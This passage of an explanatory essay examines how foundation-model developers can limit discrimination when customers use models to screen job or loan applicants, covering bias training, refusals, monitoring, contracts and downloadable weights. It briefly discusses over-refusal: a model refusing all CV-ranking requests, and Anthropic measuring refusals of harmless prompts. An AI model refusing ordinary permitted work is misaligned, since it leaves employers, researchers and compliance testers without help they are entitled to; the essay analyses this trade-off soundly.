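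Before training a bias away, a developer has to decide what result it wants. Tamkin and colleagues deliberately left open whether to correct a preference for historically disadvantaged groups, and described their prompts as "a dial" that others could set. A developer with American customers has less freedom, because Title VII also protects men and white applicants. Training a model not to discriminate by name also won't remove the disparate impact of a job requirement that the employer has chosen.

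Developers also train models to refuse some requests, often for uses that their usage rules prohibit. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes Meta's report on Llama 2, which lists discrimination and unqualified financial advice among the risks that training with human feedback was meant to reduce. Both correspond to bans in the model's licence.

Refusals work best when the instruction to discriminate is explicit. If a recruiter in situation A writes "leave out anyone over fifty", the model can recognise the problem from the prompt alone. The same is true of an integrator's prompt in situation B, unless the integrator describes the task as scoring how well two texts match. In situation C, a general refusal would block the use the customer has contracted for, though the model could still refuse an illegal instruction. A firm in situation D can train the model to stop refusing.

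Refusals can keep a developer's tests from detecting bias. Salinas and colleagues used names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race. A developer that tested only prompts stating race could have missed the disparities between names.

A model that refused every request to rank CVs would block some discriminatory uses, but also many harmless ones. Employers who review the rankings properly could not use it for this task, and neither could researchers or compliance officers testing it for bias. Developers are aware of this problem, and for Claude 3, Anthropic measured how often the model refused harmless prompts because it mistook them for violations of the usage policy.

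If a model refused to help choose among applicants, the employer would still have to hire somebody, so it would turn to another model or to its own staff. Human recruiters aren't neutral, and some applicants would be worse off with the employers that Kline and colleagues tested than with the newer models that showed no clear racial gap. The comparison is incomplete, because employers vary in how biased they are and an applicant can try elsewhere, whereas one model's bias could affect the applicant at every firm that uses it.

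### Monitoring and its limits

All four companies watch for violations on the services they run. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or suspend its access, or close its account. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The terms for Meta's API, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, let Meta keep prompts and answers for as long as it needs them to detect violations.

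Monitoring can show a developer that somebody is ranking job applicants. Thousands of CVs arriving under one account, each with the same instructions, should be even easier to spot. The developer would then know about the screening tool without having asked. It still could not tell whether the customer had met the conditions of human review and notice to applicants, because both happen in the customer's office. OpenAI, for example, receives the same request whether an employer studies every recommendation or sends out the rejections unread.

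The developer also cannot easily detect discrimination from a model's inputs and outputs. When a customer uses the model to score applicants, the developer could estimate each applicant's race from their name and compare the scores, but it would then be keeping records of the inferred race of people who have never dealt with it. Unequal scores would not prove much either, since the applicants might differ in their qualifications.

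A better approach would be to copy the integrator's instructions without the real CVs and run the prompt on invented applicants who differ only in name. This would test the real prompt, which ordinary pre-release tests can't do, and would expose nobody's personal data. It is unclear how many contracts allow this. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* limit the use of customers' content to four purposes, including checking compliance with the acceptable use policy. Since Meta's policy for Llama 3 bans discrimination, a bias test of this kind might count as such a check. Business customers may still object to a supplier experimenting with their prompts.

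OpenAI used to learn what its customers were building simply by requiring them to register their applications. Until October 2022, customers also had to wait for approval. In November 2022, OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Under the old system, an integrator with a CV screener would have had to declare it, which would have turned situation B into something close to situation C.

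Registration would be far more work with today's number of customers, and a dishonest integrator could lie. But OpenAI still requires prior review for some uses, including national security and reselling direct access to its models, so requiring a short declaration from anyone who builds a hiring or lending product seems feasible.

When a developer finds a violation, it can cut off the customer, but this can also harm employers that used the software properly. If OpenAI suspended an integrator, hundreds of employers might lose their screening software in the middle of a hiring round. Stopping a screener that rejects women on instruction justifies that disruption. Few developers would accept it over a gap of three percentage points that might be chance, so enforcement will mostly reach the blatant cases.

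### Documentation and contracts

A developer can warn customers in a model card that it has not tested the model for hiring. The warning takes little effort, and in situation D the card can accompany the weights. However, Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to them.

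Contracts are enforceable, but developers mostly use them to pass responsibility to the customer. A business that uses an individual ChatGPT account must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over that use. The terms for Meta's API make an integrator responsible for its users' compliance and forbid it from "knowingly" enabling violations. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule, because an integrator that never tests its screening tool doesn't know whether the tool discriminates.

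Terms written for another purpose can have more effect. Meta sells access to some models at a discount and may train on what those customers send, so it forbids them to submit personal information. This rules out ordinary CV screening on the discounted service, because CVs contain personal information. According to the same terms, Meta does not receive the location of an integrator's users. A developer without that information couldn't apply different rules to users in Colorado or the EU.

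Contracts could help most in situation C, where the two sides negotiate and the developer can insist on bias tests and outcome reports. The published policies contain no such requirements, though privately negotiated contracts may. In situation A nobody negotiates, and many recruiters will have accepted the terms without reading them.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a firm has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor it, suspend it or take it back. Meta's Muse Glimmer needs about 17 gigabytes of memory for text and runs on consumer hardware without a network connection. A lender could process every loan application on a computer in its own office without Meta knowing that it was using the model.

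The terms for some downloadable models are also getting looser. Meta's Llama 3 policy made discrimination a breach of contract and gave an email address for reporting violations, although a rejected borrower is unlikely to know which model assessed the application. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software. Discrimination law still applies to a lender that uses Muse Glimmer, but the licence gives Meta no grounds to object to discriminatory use.

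Downloadable weights also make some kinds of prevention easier. An outside researcher can test the model without the developer's permission, and a lender can edit the model's internal representation of race or gender, as Karvonen and Marks did.

All of that depends on the lender wanting to look for bias. If it doesn't, the developer's last chance to act is before it publishes the weights, when it can still train the model, run tests like those of Tamkin and colleagues, and put the results where the next user will find them.
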